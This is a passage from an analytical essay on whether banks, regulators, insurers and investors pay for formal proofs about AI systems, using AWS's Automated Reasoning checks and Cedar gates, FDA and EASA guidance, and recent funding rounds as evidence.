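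AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which is a best case. The figure doesn't give the share of wrong answers that pass the checks, which a bank also needs to know. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong, five wrong answers reach customers if the checks let through 1% of them, and 50 do if the checks let through 10%. ARC's soundness figure is closer to that share, but it comes from its developers' own benchmarks, so a bank should measure the rate on its own policy.

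The checks show whether an answer follows from the policy. Amazon (2024) also advertised that they show "exactly why a model arrived at an outcome", which is false because the model may have reached the answer by luck. Validators who require explainability, as Virgin Money's do, would still need other evidence about the model.

It is hard to tell who pays for AWS's Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* describes financial firms checking investment advice, hospitals checking guidance for patients and drug companies checking marketing claims, without naming any of them. AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* refers to customers in six industries. A post aimed at banks, AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks*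 (2025), opens by mentioning Nasdaq, State Bank of India and Bridgewater as users of AI models, not of the checks. The consultancy PwC has endorsed the checks by name, but it earns money helping clients use AWS.

AWS keeps extending the service, which suggests that some customers use it. In 2026 it added Sydney to the three regions in the United States and three in Europe where the service was already available (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026). But this is limited evidence of demand, because adding a region costs little for a cloud company that already runs data centres there.

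AWS charges for guardrails by the volume of text they check, which is a very different business from selling a proved product. If the charge were 20 cents per 1,000 short answers, a bank whose chatbot gave 10 million answers a year would pay $2,000. A specialist company could not cover the cost of a $1.5 million proof this way, because it would need 750 such customers. AWS can, because it spreads the cost of one system over all its customers and also earns money from the AI models that the checks make safer to use.

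### Gates avoid the translation problem

AWS's other product of this kind, the Cedar gate, needs no translation while an agent is running, because a payment request already has a field for the amount. A language model may help write a rule from English, but only once, before the system goes live, and a person can check the result. Automated Reasoning checks have to translate every answer without a person checking the translation.

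This makes a gate a much stronger purchase for a bank. The remaining errors are the ones that could affect the refund agent, and a validator can look for each of them before the first payment.

Cedar is open source, so anyone can run the engine and benefit from AWS's proofs without paying. A specialist competing with AWS would have to charge for something else, such as writing a bank's rules or proving properties of them. If AWS published adoption figures for gates, they would therefore be clearer evidence of demand for control over agents than of willingness to pay for proof.

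### What aviation, medicine and insurance accept

Aircraft makers can already replace some tests of conventional software with proofs. Neural networks have no equally settled exchange. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a joint study of formal methods for machine learning, using a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component. One property they considered was stability, meaning that a small change in a sensor reading must not change the estimate much. If *f* is the network, the requirement for any two readings *x* and *y* is

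‖x − y‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ

EASA's guidance treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence for properties like stability. Developers still need test data to show that the estimates are right, because a network that answered "100 flights" to every input would pass a stability check.

Makers of AI medical devices mostly give regulators test results, sometimes including clinical studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reduced the cost of updating these devices, and update costs matter a great deal to a seller of proofs. Since December 2024, its final guidance has let manufacturers get planned changes to an AI device approved in advance, without a new application for each one, if they describe the changes, how they will test them and what could go wrong.

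Proof could fit this arrangement. In an insulin pump, for example, an AI model could recommend doses while a small program blocks any dose above the doctor's limit. A proof that the program always blocks such doses would hold for every later version of the model, but it would not show that a permitted dose was the right one. The FDA allows manufacturers to submit such evidence but has not promised to require fewer tests in return, so any reduction would depend on the reviewer's judgement.

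Insurers could reward proof most directly, by charging lower premiums. They have reason to look for better evidence. A report by the broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, found that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left large gaps in coverage. The starting number was presumably small, since few companies used generative AI in 2021. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised since 2018, and it judges the risk from statistical evidence of the model's performance.

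In theory, insurers could offer a large discount for proof. Suppose a bank's agent causes insured losses averaging $100,000 a year, a proved gate would cut them to $60,000, and the insurer adds 30% for its costs and profit. The annual premium would fall from $130,000 to $78,000. Over two years the bank would save $104,000, enough to cover the extra $100,000 that each customer pays for proof in the earlier example. But insurers have no claims history for proved gates, so they can't know whether one would cut annual losses by $40,000 or $4,000. No published discount for a machine-checked proof seems to exist yet.

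### Investors' money and customers' money

Investors have been much quicker than customers to pay for verified AI. Harmonic, which began with mathematics, raised $120 million in November 2025. Axiom, another company building AI that writes checkable proofs, raised $64 million the same autumn. Code Metal raised $125 million in February 2026. These three rounds total $309 million, about 20 times the $15 million that a first proof and its upkeep cost in the original example. They show that investors expect a market, but not that one exists. Some of the money is a bet on AI that reasons well in general, which would pay off even if nobody bought a proof.

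Code Metal seems closest to the market. It translates software from one programming language to another, often for specialised military or industrial hardware, and checks that the new version behaves like the old one. Its customers include defence contractors, who need the translation whether or not they care about proof and would otherwise have to test the new code at length. Dodds found the same motive in the manager who wanted help with compliance tests. The contracts are therefore good evidence that customers pay for trustworthy translation, but weaker evidence of what they would pay for the proof alone.

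Theorem's best-known work, with Anthropic on the 123 libraries, was a demonstration. Imandra sells reasoning tools to financial firms and other companies, but hasn't published figures that separate demand for proof from demand for consulting. The table grades the main evidence of private demand, including some from earlier years.

| Evidence | Strength | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AWS hired Galois to verify cryptographic code | Paid contract | Proof |
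| Code Metal's defence customers | Paid contracts, with few public terms | Translated code, with proof as part of the checking |
| Companies using Automated Reasoning checks | Paid use, mostly by unnamed customers | Fewer wrong answers, with a formal check as the means |
| Aave's commitment to formal verification | Public commitment | Proof |
| The PRA's SS1/23 | Supervisor's rule | Independent validation, by any suitable method |
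| The FCA's AI testing schemes | Pilots | Test results |
| Opet's letter to suppliers | Statement of interest | Continuous evidence about security |
| UBS's prize to Aesthetic Integration | Statement of interest | Ideas for checking trading rules |

The two clear requests for proof came from a cloud company and a blockchain lender. Both would suffer badly from a single bug and could judge what they were getting.

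### Are tests, certificates and contracts enough?

Most buyers behave as if existing safeguards were enough. A bank can test a chatbot, ask its supplier for a security certificate and write a contract that makes the supplier pay for mistakes. These steps will probably satisfy its regulator, and its lawyers already know how to handle them. Most of Dodds's sales calls ended without a project, which suggests the same.

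Contracts are the weakest of these protections for an AI agent that can move large sums. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If a bank pays $500,000 a year for an agent that then sends $50 million to a thief, the supplier would owe at most about 1% of the loss under that limit. Insurance might cover some of the rest, unless the policy excludes it. A certificate would not help once the money had gone, and tests would have helped only if someone had tried the thief's method.

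The best evidence that buyers are dissatisfied comes from the bankers at the Bank of England's roundtables and Opet at JPMorgan, because they had no product to sell. The bankers doubted that traditional validation could cope with generative AI, and Opet thought annual compliance checks were inadequate. But both asked for more testing or monitoring, so they can't be counted as customers for proof. They may not have known that a supplier could cheaply prove that a system obeys a payment limit, since AI made this possible only recently.

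A bank could find out what proof is worth to it, without waiting for a supervisor, by asking each bidder for two prices for the same payment gate. One price would cover thorough tests, and the other would cover the same tests plus a machine-checked proof. The bank could then see which price it was willing to pay.
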